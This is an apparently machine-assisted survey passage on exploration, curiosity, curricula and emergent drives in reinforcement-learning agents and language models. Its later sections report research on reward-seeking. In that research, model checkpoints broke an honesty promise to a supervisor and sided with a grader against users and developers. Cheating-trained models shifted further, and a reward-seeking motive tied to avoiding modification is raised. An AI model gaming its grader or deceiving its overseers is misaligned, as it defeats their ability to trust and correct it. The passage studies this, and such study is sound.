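Researchers also test language models on existing games. *BALROG* (2024) combines six sets of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists these from easy to hard as BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. In 2024, models did fairly well on the easier games without any practice, but all were very far from solving NetHack, and they did worse when they saw images as well as text. Those results are a poor guide to current models, given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 moved within six months of 2026. The textbook still warns readers not to expect a high score on NetHack, whether they play it themselves or have their agents play it.

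BALROG and ARC-AGI-3 test different abilities. People have written about NetHack, one of the games in BALROG, since the 1980s, so a language model's training data probably includes the game's rules and a good deal of advice. The model's main difficulty is applying this information over thousands of moves. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover the rules, but each game is short.

### Do agents fail because they lack drives?

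So far, Craftax gives little support to the idea that agents fail at unfamiliar games because they lack curiosity. If that were the reason, adding a novelty reward and changing nothing else should help, especially where rewards are hard to find, and full Craftax is a good place to test this. Matthews and colleagues tried rewarding the agent for what was new over its whole training and for what was new within an episode, and neither led to material progress. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), a method with no novelty reward and no entropy term did about as well after a billion steps as methods that had them. Other forms of curiosity might work better.

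A lack of curiosity also seems unlikely to explain why one agent often failed to find diamonds in Craftax-Classic. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent that, after 10 billion steps, earned almost every achievement in each episode but found a diamond in only about 35% of 10,000 test episodes. Curiosity is supposed to help an agent find its first reward, but this agent had already found many diamonds. Half of its episodes ended within 632 steps, far short of the 10,000-step limit, so it may often have died before reaching a diamond.

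### Or because their training tasks were too narrow?

If the task generator is narrow, failures should instead cluster in situations it leaves out. More tasks from the same generator should help little, but a small amount of practice on a missing situation should help a lot. The XLand agents mostly fit this pattern. They fell into pits, which their training worlds never contained, and half an hour of practice taught them to lead a co-player to the right floor. AdA's failure to push objects with a tool fits less well, because extra training on that task didn't help.

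Human-written strategies can be just as narrow. The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

A narrow generator can also hide a weakness if the test comes from the same source. The Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, until few puzzles in the test are new. As evidence, the Foundation reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt did not include it. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*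 (2025) had earlier questioned whether OpenAI's o3 score of 87.5% on the first test showed intelligence or a weakness in the test.

The same doubt applies to the recent scores on ARC-AGI-3. Its private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder, but outsiders can't inspect what the companies trained on. If the models have learned to play this kind of game rather than how to learn new games, they should do much worse on interactive puzzles with a different format.

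### Or because they had too little practice or memory?

If the problem is too little practice, more steps in the same game should help even when the reward stays the same. This is largely true in Craftax-Classic, where agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model, got about 47% of the maximum reward after a million steps and 90% after a billion. Practice is a less satisfying remedy by Chollet's measure, which divides skill by experience, because practice increases both. It also doesn't help in ARC-AGI-3, where every game is new to the agent.

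If the problem is memory, the same network should do much better when it can keep more of its past, without any change to its weights or rewards. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved between moves and its history compressed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted this kind of change as fair because the settings are available to every customer and OpenAI did not develop them for the test.

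GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory mattered even more than the amount of reasoning. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard harness, its best score was 62.7%. Memory also helps trained agents in Craftax. When Dedieu and colleagues removed the memory from their model-free agent, its reward fell from 55.5% to 41.8%.

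An agent that doesn't remember which doors it has tried will keep trying the same ones, and an observer may mistake this for a lack of curiosity. Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agent had this problem, and either a novelty reward or a better memory reduced it. Researchers who see an agent repeat itself should therefore test its memory before they conclude that it lacks curiosity.

The language models learned from human writing, so their success does not refute the earlier claims about curiosity. An agent that learned ARC-AGI-3 games from scratch would be a better test. The closest example is the network that won a small preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It learned during play which actions would change the picture and favored them in its search, which is close to a built-in curiosity.

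## Do varied tasks replace curiosity?

AdA learned to explore without any reward for novelty, and so did its teacher. This could mean that enough varied tasks make curiosity unnecessary, or that the designers gave curiosity's function to another part of the system. There is good evidence for both. Varied tasks can teach an agent to explore when exploring leads to reward, but AdA and the XLand agents also relied on a program that picked tasks they could still learn from. In some hard games that offer no easier tasks to practise on, agents with no measure of novelty still do badly.

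### Exploring because it pays

In the earlier puzzle with three objects, an agent learned to test new pairs simply because this earned more task reward over several attempts. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for this kind of learning. The task has to repeat, so that what the agent finds out early is still useful later, and the agent has to remember it. Training also has to credit early actions for rewards that come in later attempts.

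They tested these conditions on slot machines with three arms, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. After every attempt, the program had a 1/n chance of bringing in a new machine, so the agent had n attempts on average to find the best arm and use it. They also used Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid, where reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t points. The agent was Llama 3.2, a small language model, further trained to predict the return of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards. It got no bonus for novelty.

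On the scale below, 0 is random play and 1 is a player who already knows the best choice:

| Average attempts per task | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With 30 attempts, the agent beat two standard methods that have exploration built in. Thompson sampling scored 0.614, and a method that occasionally picks an arm at random scored 0.499. Memory mattered as much as repetition. On the slot machines, cutting the agent's memory from 64 tokens to 32 lowered its score from 0.547 to −0.052. In Frozen Lake, which takes more steps per attempt, a cut from 1,024 tokens to 256 was enough to lower the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

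When n is 1, every attempt is on a new machine, so nothing the agent learns about one machine can help with the next. No player, however curious, could do better than chance. Low scores in such cases show that exploring had stopped being useful, not necessarily that the agent had stopped exploring.

To test the condition about later rewards, the researchers trained the agent to care only about the current attempt. It did about as well on the slot machines as before. They suggest that it was doing something like Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible payout rate for each arm and chooses the arm with the highest one. For example, if arm A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, arm B is untried, and the player initially considers every payout rate equally likely, A looks better on average, but Thompson sampling still picks B about 42% of the time. Llama's predictions seem to vary with accidental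 details of the record, which has a similar effect, and its choices became less varied as the evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts have no theory of why this happens.

If they are right, some of the exploration came from noise in the network and not from learning that information leads to reward. But in Frozen Lake, where a useful discovery takes several steps, ignoring later attempts lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. This suggests that the agent learned there that exploring was worthwhile.

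The experiment also left out the hardest part of exploration, finding reward in the first place. Rentschler and Roberts collected all the training data by choosing actions at random, and the agent learned from the recordings. Random actions reach the goal of a small grid often enough for this to work, but they would almost never complete a long chain of correct choices. Llama had also learned from human writing before the experiment.

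### When exploring costs something first

An agent can learn to give up reward for information, at least in small problems. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that played slot machines whose arms were related. It learned to make one pull that earned nothing, and then to use the information it gained.

This often fails in harder problems. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods trained on total reward never learn to explore when exploring means giving up reward early on. The earlier choice between a certain half point and an unknown object shows why. The object has a 1/3 chance of always giving a full point. An agent that has not yet learned to use the result loses 1/6 of a point on average each time it tries the object. Training therefore discourages it from trying the object, which prevents it from learning how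 to use the result.

Training exploration and exploitation separately can avoid this trap, and *First-Explore* found that it worked much better on such problems. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had similarly argued that training on later reward can in principle produce the best possible exploration but is difficult in practice. AdA may have run into the same problem, since its first-trial score was the same whether it had one trial or eight.

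A well-chosen task reward can still make an agent explore better than a curiosity reward does. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared people and agents in Crafter, the 2D version of Minecraft. Two agents had intrinsic rewards, one based on entropy and the other on information gain. A third agent, with a reward based on the game's achievements, did better than both on most of the five measures of exploration. Adults did better than both curious agents on all five. But the task reward was tailored to Crafter, much as Dreamer's milestones were tailored to collecting diamonds, so its success is better evidence for good milestones than for varied tasks.

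### Is the curriculum curious?

The formula that the curriculum used to choose AdA's tasks resembles a curiosity reward:

| Use | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AdA's choice of tasks | \|rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ\| | error in predicting return |
| Simplest curiosity reward | C · E | error in predicting what happens |
| Schmidhuber's learning progress | E − E′ | how much the error shrinks with learning |

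AdA's formula is closest to the simplest curiosity reward, but it uses the error in predicting return instead of the error in predicting events. It differs from learning progress because it doesn't subtract the error that remains after practice. Suppose a task ends with a coin toss for one point. Even a perfect predictor expects half a point and is wrong by half a point every time, so AdA's formula keeps giving this task a high score. Learning progress on the task is zero because practice can't reduce the error. This is less of a problem in XLand 2.0 than it would be elsewhere, because its tasks restart almost identically each time.

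*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* cites a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber for the idea of such a score, and compares the selected tasks to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child is nearly able to do. The researchers also tried a score even closer to curiosity. AdA's internal model predicts what AdA will be inclined to do one step later, and this score measured how much the real next observation changed that inclination. Choosing tasks this way worked as well as the standard formula when AdA had 13 trials, but less well when it had one.

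Using a signal to choose the agent's tasks has different effects from using it to reward the agent's actions. In an XLand task where a ball rolls unpredictably in one corner and has nothing to do with the goal, an agent rewarded for prediction errors would have a reason to stand and watch the ball. AdA would not, because only the goal earns reward. But a curriculum can't guide the agent within a task, for instance by sending it into a room it hasn't seen.

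The curriculum is therefore not a drive in AdA, but it serves part of the purpose that curiosity is supposed to serve. Its contribution was large, since AdA kept its advantage over random sampling even after the team counted the computing used to test candidate tasks. AdA is good evidence that an agent can do without a curiosity reward, but much weaker evidence that a training system can do without any measure of what the agent has yet to learn.

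Choosing suitable tasks for an agent doesn't make the agent curious, so AdA's success counts against claims that the agent itself needs a curiosity reward. But people who say that curiosity is necessary usually mean that something has to direct learning towards what is new and learnable, and AdA's success is compatible with that broader claim.

### Which of the extra signals are drives?

Since a drive has to make an agent value certain states whatever its task, most of the extra signals in these systems are not drives:

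| System | Signal | Is it a drive? |
|---|---|---|
| XLand agents | task filter | No. It changes what the agent practises, but not what it values. |
| XLand agents | self reward-play, in the first two generations | Nearly. It rewarded the agent for changing its task reward in every game. |
| AdA | choice of tasks by prediction error | No, though it does some of curiosity's work. |
| AdA | imitation of a smaller teacher | No. The teacher had no curiosity reward either. |
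| Dreamer | entropy term | No. It favours varied actions but no particular states. |
| Dreamer | milestones | No. They belong to the task, though they also work as an exploration bonus. |
| Dreamer | small reward for health | Unclear, because the agent had only one task. |
| Dreamer | reconstruction loss | No. It shapes what the network represents, but not what it seeks. |
| Gato and SIMA 1 | copying recorded actions | No, but the people whose play SIMA 1 copied had drives. |
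| SIMA 2 | tasks and scores from Gemini | No, but Gemini's idea of a good task comes from human writing. |

Self reward-play is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that these agents learned from task rewards alone, because Stooke and colleagues left open whether the task filter would have been enough without it. AdA's teacher learned without self reward-play, which partly answers the question. But the teacher could also see its reward and used a different learning algorithm, and either difference may have made exploration easier.

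### Asking a language model what is interesting

A curriculum based on prediction errors can't distinguish useful tasks from pointless ones. An agent could learn to leave a cube one metre from a wall, then two metres, then three, and make progress every time without learning much of value. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to choose among the tasks an agent is able to learn. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, its choices should partly reflect what people find interesting.

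*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further and has a language model write new tasks as code. The model proposes a task based on a few related ones from an archive, then compares it with the most similar archived tasks and judges whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile enough to keep. This check is useful because the archive is too long for the model to read at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

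Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, also has a language model propose what to do next. According to Hafner and colleagues, it gets about as far through the game's items as Dreamer does. But it acts using high-level commands that engineers wrote for Minecraft, so it skips much of what Dreamer had to learn.

These systems are poor evidence that curiosity is unnecessary, even when the agent doing the tasks has no curiosity reward. They draw on human curiosity through the language model, as SIMA 2's practice loop does. OMNI in effect argues that learnability isn't enough, and that something must also supply a sense of what is interesting.

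In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) use similar ideas to define open-ended systems. The output of such a system must be novel, meaning that it keeps surprising an observer, and learnable, meaning that the observer can come to understand it. Television static would fail because there is nothing to learn from it, and a clock would fail because it soon stops being surprising. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense.

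Even if they are right, the AI may not need a curiosity drive. Their definition is about what a system produces, not how its designers reward it. A generator of varied tasks could in principle keep producing novel and learnable challenges even if no part of the system is rewarded for novelty.

### Hard games with no easier version

A curriculum can help only if there are easier tasks to choose from. Some Atari games are hard because they offer none. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps, and reaching the first key takes about 70 correct decisions. The player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms to finish the first level. Pitfall has very sparse rewards and many rooms that look alike. In Venture, enemies chase a player who takes too long.

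Dreamer does badly at all three. In Hafner and colleagues' results, it averages 1,852 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for a human gamer, and scores 0 on Pitfall, where the human gets 6,464. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), which uses the published Dreamer runs, also reports a score of 0 on Venture, where the human gets 1,188.

Dreamer scored 0 on Pitfall, where random play loses 229 points, so it learned to avoid penalties. This may have made exploration harder, because an agent that has only ever received penalties has an incentive to stay where it is.

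Researchers have worked on these games for years by rewarding novelty. Random Network Distillation (RND), from 2018, trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction errors are larger on unfamiliar images, and the agent gets those errors as a reward. Agent57 and its successor MEME also use intrinsic rewards. Go-Explore instead saves promising situations, returns to them, and explores from there.

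Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, collected results for several of these methods and compared them with their own, called GowU. The table adds Dreamer, the human gamer, and Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado built:

| Player | Use of novelty | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | none | 1,852 | 0 | 0 |
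| Human gamer | | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| Wayfarer | intrinsic rewards for separate skills | 4,187 | −3 | 1,619 |
| RND | novelty reward | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | novelty reward | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| Go-Explore | return to saved situations | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU | return to saved situations, with ties broken by novelty | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The amounts of training differ, so these scores don't isolate the value of novelty. Dreamer trained on 200 million frames. GowU used up to 600 million for its search alone, then far more to train the agent that produced the final scores. The table also shows that a novelty reward doesn't guarantee success, because RND made no progress on Pitfall.

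The type of novelty reward also matters. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a reward for learning progress instead of prediction error. Agents trained with it reached a meaningful score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while agents trained with RND took 50 million.

### What the newer agents add

Wayfarer gives the best controlled evidence that intrinsic rewards help, because Lintunen and Machado also trained it without them. It learns functions u of the image that change slowly as the agent moves through the game, so a large change usually means that it has travelled a long way. It then trains pairs of skills, one to raise each function and one to lower it. The skill that raises u gets this reward:

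r = u(xₜ₊ₙ) − u(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the image at one step and xₜ₊ₙ is the image n steps later. A separate network, trained only on the game's score, chooses at each point among the 18 ordinary actions and 10 skills. After 100 million frames on ten hard games, the full agent scored 1.44 times as much as the version without skills, averaged over the middle half of the results.

In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, an early version of u followed the two slowest cars, which the player can't affect. A skill trained on it would have been rewarded for the cars' movement. Lintunen and Machado fixed this by also training the network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This pushed the network towards things the agent controls, and u then followed the player's position.

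Wayfarer did much better than Dreamer on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture but much worse on Solaris and Beam Rider, and overall the two were about level. Dreamer did fairly well on Private Eye, a detective game in which the player needs about 600 correct decisions to find a gun. It averaged about 26,000 points, while Rainbow, which also has no novelty reward, averaged only about 160. The claim that hard exploration is impossible without curiosity is therefore too strong, even for games with no helpful milestones.

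GowU separates exploring from learning, so no agent learns how to play during its search. It runs many copies of a game, each repeating a random action for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy. If several are tied, the program picks the one in the least familiar situation.

Once the search has found a good route, a policy learns to follow it, starting near the last reward. Each time the policy succeeds, the program moves the starting point a little earlier, until the policy can play from the beginning. This turns one very hard task into a series of easier ones, as a designer does by lengthening the chain of choices one step at a time.

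The final GowU policy learns only from the game's own rewards. Yet when Mhammedi and Cohan removed novelty from the search on Montezuma's Revenge, exploration failed. As with AdA, the agent benefits from a program outside it that keeps track of what is unfamiliar. The method also depends on returning to saved situations, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a robot.

These results don't show what varied tasks could do for a game like Montezuma's Revenge, because the agents practised on one game at a time. A direct test would train one agent on thousands of other exploration games with ordinary rewards and measure how quickly it learned Montezuma's Revenge. If that agent did as well as one with a novelty reward, variety would have replaced curiosity in a case where curiosity clearly helps.

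### Does the agent keep exploring without its curriculum?

Within XLand 2.0, varied tasks do replace curiosity. AdA needed the curriculum to learn to explore, but it still experiments and improves from trial to trial during tests, when no program chooses its tasks.

What AdA learned, though, is to explore when this is likely to pay off soon. Suppose a player can take a certain half point in every trial, or try one of 20 unknown objects. One of the objects gives a full point every time, and the others give nothing. The average totals are:

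| Strategy | 6 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the half point | 3 | 50 |
| Try new objects until one works, then repeat it | 1.05 | 90.5 |

An agent trained only on episodes of up to six trials would correctly learn not to search. It would then do badly in an episode of 100 trials unless it recognised that the extra trials made searching worthwhile. An agent with a strong curiosity reward would search in both cases, losing about two points in the short episode and gaining about 40 in the long one. A built-in drive to explore is therefore wasteful when exploring isn't worthwhile, but useful when an agent has to explore for longer than it ever did in training.

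In a small example from Rentschler and Roberts, some agents found the goal in Frozen Lake by chance and then stopped exploring, even though a shorter route would have earned more reward. An agent trained only on task reward also has no particular reason to explore when it has no task.

Skills learned from intrinsic rewards can also carry over to new places. Lintunen and Machado tested two skills that Wayfarer had learned when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In rooms it had never visited, one skill still moved it right and down ladders, and the other moved it left along ropes. Both avoided deadly skulls. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and two selected skills in one game aren't enough to tell how often skills transfer this way.

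Varied tasks could also help find a good curiosity reward rather than replace one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Ferran Alet and colleagues in which an outer search generates exploration bonuses and evaluates each one by how well agents learn with it under ordinary reinforcement learning. The bonuses it found worked across very different kinds of problems.

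## Do survival, social and reward-seeking tendencies appear without being built in?

AdA learned to explore because exploring earned task reward, whereas other designers build that tendency in. Training could produce other tendencies in the same way, such as avoiding danger or fights. The XLand agents learned to avoid some conflicts with other players, but they never learned to avoid pits they couldn't climb out of. The strongest evidence of an unintended tendency is a 2026 finding that some language models did what they believed would score well, even when they believed their developers wanted the opposite.

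### When a means becomes a habit

The can-collecting robot described earlier recharges because a robot with a full battery finds more cans. Suppose its shift is about to end and it has enough power for one last search. If it recharges only to find more cans, it will skip the charger and search, but if it has a habit of recharging whenever its battery is low, it will go to the charger and collect one fewer can. The textbook robot is bound to have the habit, because it observes only its battery level and not the time left in its shift.

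A robot that recharges out of habit normally behaves just like one that recharges only as a means to reward. Researchers can detect the habit only by testing the robot where recharging no longer helps it get reward.

Training can produce habits even in agents that observe enough to do better. Suppose an agent can walk along a ledge or take a detour that costs 10 points. Walkers fall 5% of the time, and in most worlds a fall costs 400 points, so the detour saves 20 points on average and is worth 10 overall. In one training world in ten, falls are harmless, and there the detour simply wastes 10 points. Compared with never taking the detour, the average gains are:

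| Policy | Average gain per world |
|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
| Take it only where falls are costly | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The habit is worth eight points and the exception only one more, so the agent will probably learn the habit long before the exception. If harmless ledges never occur in training, learning the exception adds no points.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing AI behaviour in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. These patterns can gain or lose influence through selection. For example, a pattern might make a robot grab whenever it sees trash in the middle of its view. The robot can do this without any concept of a clean room, and it might also grab things its owner wanted to keep.

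Designers can encourage the same problem by rewarding a means directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix goals people want for their own sake with goals that are only steps towards them. Dreamer's milestones are an example. If a Dreamer agent started an episode holding an iron pickaxe next to a diamond, it would still earn points by chopping wood.

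### Staying alive and keeping options open

Agents in XLand have little reason to learn to stay alive, although survival is useful in almost any task that takes time and so seems a likely habit for a generalist agent to acquire. An agent tagged by another player loses only about 22 of its 900 steps, plus the time it takes to walk back.

XLand's training worlds had no inescapable pits. Stooke and colleagues take the agents' later falls into chasms as a sign that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. Agents learn caution where carelessness reduces their reward, and the falls also suggest that an agent can be competent at a wide range of tasks without any general tendency to protect itself.

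Dreamer had a much stronger incentive to stay alive in Minecraft, because dying ended the episode before it could earn the rewards for later milestones. Its small reward for health could also have taught it caution, so its behaviour can't show whether the milestone rewards alone would have done so.

Keeping options open is useful mainly when an agent doesn't yet know what it will need. An XLand agent sees its whole goal from the first step, so it usually loses nothing by throwing an irrelevant cube off a ledge. AdA has more reason to be careful, because a hidden rule can make any object useful and combining objects wrongly can use them up. But its world resets after each trial, so it loses at most 40 seconds to a mistake. Keeping options open would help an agent much more if its mistakes were permanent.

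### Do the XLand agents avoid conflict?

Stooke and colleagues looked for social behaviour in 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, saved at different points in its training. They paired every copy with every copy, including itself, and tested each of the 169 (13 × 13) pairings in 1,000 worlds. The copies had never trained against each other.

In one game, an agent had to put either of two spheres on a certain floor, while the other player wanted one of the spheres on a different floor. The spheres were equally far from the agent's target, so its only reason to prefer one was to avoid interfering with the other player.

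Later copies chose the uncontested sphere more often. Doing so kept a copy's score about level when it played against itself. Early copies didn't avoid conflict, and they scored less and less as their opponents became more experienced.

The agents must have learned to avoid conflict in other games, since they never trained against these opponents and avoiding conflict brought no clear benefit here. But it didn't reduce their reward either, so the experiment can't show whether they would still avoid conflict if it did. Researchers could test this by moving the uncontested sphere farther away and measuring how much reward the agent gives up to avoid the other player. It is also possible that later copies were just better at noticing which sphere the other player was after.

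The final agent doesn't seem to avoid conflict in general. In a game where it had to hold a hilltop, it pushed the other player away whenever they came near. In another, it took a yellow sphere that the other player was holding and kept it.

Stooke and colleagues report that their XLand agent tags players who are holding an object related to its goal, whatever those players mean to do with the object. In a cooperative game, it could therefore remove a partner who was bringing the object over to help. The agent also seeks out other players regardless of what they are trying to do. Stooke and colleagues describe this as gathering information, which is useful in XLand because players can't see each other's goals. If the agent wanted company, it should also stay near a player who had no effect on its task, even when doing so reduced its reward.

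### Cooperation in a game of Chicken

Stooke and colleagues also made a version of Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In XLand, each agent could cooperate with the other or try to dominate it. These payoffs, which are made up, show the structure of such a game:

| Your score | The other player cooperates | The other player dominates |
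|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You dominate | 4 | 0 |

If the other player dominates with probability q, you score 3 − 2q on average by cooperating and 4 − 4q by dominating. Cooperating is better when q is greater than 1/2, so a selfish player should cooperate with someone who is likely to dominate and dominate someone who is likely to cooperate.

When the saved copies played against themselves, later copies cooperated more. But agents tended to dominate copies from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires ability from both players, so it may be harder with a less capable one. Another possible explanation is that weak players are easier to dominate.

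Neither explanation requires the agent to care about the other player. Copies of AdA also divided their work without any social reward, because they shared a goal. These experiments are evidence that agents can learn social skills and conventions from task rewards, but not that they acquire social motives.

The 13 copies also come from one training run. Testing each pairing in 1,000 worlds makes it unlikely that a few unusual layouts caused the trends, but a second run might have produced an agent with different tendencies.

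### When the wrong goal fits the training

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In the standard example, published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin in the platform game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent still has its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

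When the coin is always on the right, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so neither has an advantage during training. If the designers moved the coin in 5% of levels, an agent that ran right and missed it in those levels would earn 5% less than one that looked for it.

XLand does something similar on a huge scale. Its goals change from task to task, so an agent that always went to the purple sphere would fail in most games. Varied tasks are a good defence against accidental cues like the position of the coin, but they don't help when a cue accompanies reward in every task. For a language model, one such cue is whatever earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers.

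### Pleasing the grader

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that training on reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward. It is hard to tell whether a particular model does, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to please the developers.

The full paper by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gets around this by changing what models believe. The researchers used a language model to generate roughly 4,600 documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents claiming that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style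 it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over leadership's.

The documents have to describe two parties that disagree, because when early tests described only one, models often inferred that other parties would agree with it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognise this as a test. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

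The researchers measured the difference between the two copies as:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often a behaviour occurs in the copy that thinks the grader wants it, and R₂ is how often it occurs in the copy that thinks the grader wants the opposite. The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

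They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and finishing its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership prefers honesty | Believes the reverse | Δ |
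|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't make it less honest. The 9% figure is more revealing because the model mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

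The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, although the strength of the trend varied across tests. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

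Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher score shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A model's internal representations also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

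The o3 results come from checkpoints of a single run, mostly on coding tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they are a poor guide to the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. Their test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants reward for another purpose, such as preventing its developers from modifying it. The distinction matters because that purpose would be close to a survival motive.

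### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Suppose a model gets 1,000 training attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, such a trick can earn reward at most ten times, while a strategy that works on every task can still earn it up to 1,000 times.

This argument is qualitative, like most arguments about which traits training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring these training pressures, so that researchers can compare and test such arguments.

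*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this hypothesis in a toy model. The model can solve each task either by reasoning about reward or by using an ordinary skill. The central idea resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s − s′)

Here p is the share of answers that use reward-seeking reasoning, s is how often those answers succeed, and s′ is how often the others succeed. Suppose reward-seeking starts in one answer in 1,000 and succeeds 20 percentage points more often. If it keeps that advantage for 20 units of training, until answers using ordinary skill succeed as often, reward-seeking grows to about 5% of answers on a single task. With ten tasks, where progress on each carries over to the others at half strength, it grows 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as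 fast and reaches nearly 100%.

This example assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The toy model in *Physics of RL* is less extreme, but its conclusion still depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as ordinary skills. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. Training also continues until the model stops changing, so adding tasks adds training as well as variety.

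A commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between tasks too, though it isn't reward-seeking. This is a strong objection to the idea that varied training is dangerous in itself. Such training should favour whatever works across many tasks, which could be careful reasoning or doing what the user asked.

The starting point also matters, because if p is zero in the equation, it stays at zero. The XLand agents started with random networks, were trained on no human writing and never saw their reward, so they had little chance to learn the concept of a grader. A language model has probably been trained on text about graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this dependence on the starting model, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

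AdA is harder to classify because its inputs include its reward. The simulator gives that reward exactly when AdA's goal is true, so seeking the reward and seeking the goal lead to the same behavior. Researchers could separate them by giving AdA rewards that contradict its stated goal and observing which it pursues in later trials.

### Leaving out human drives does not fix the goal

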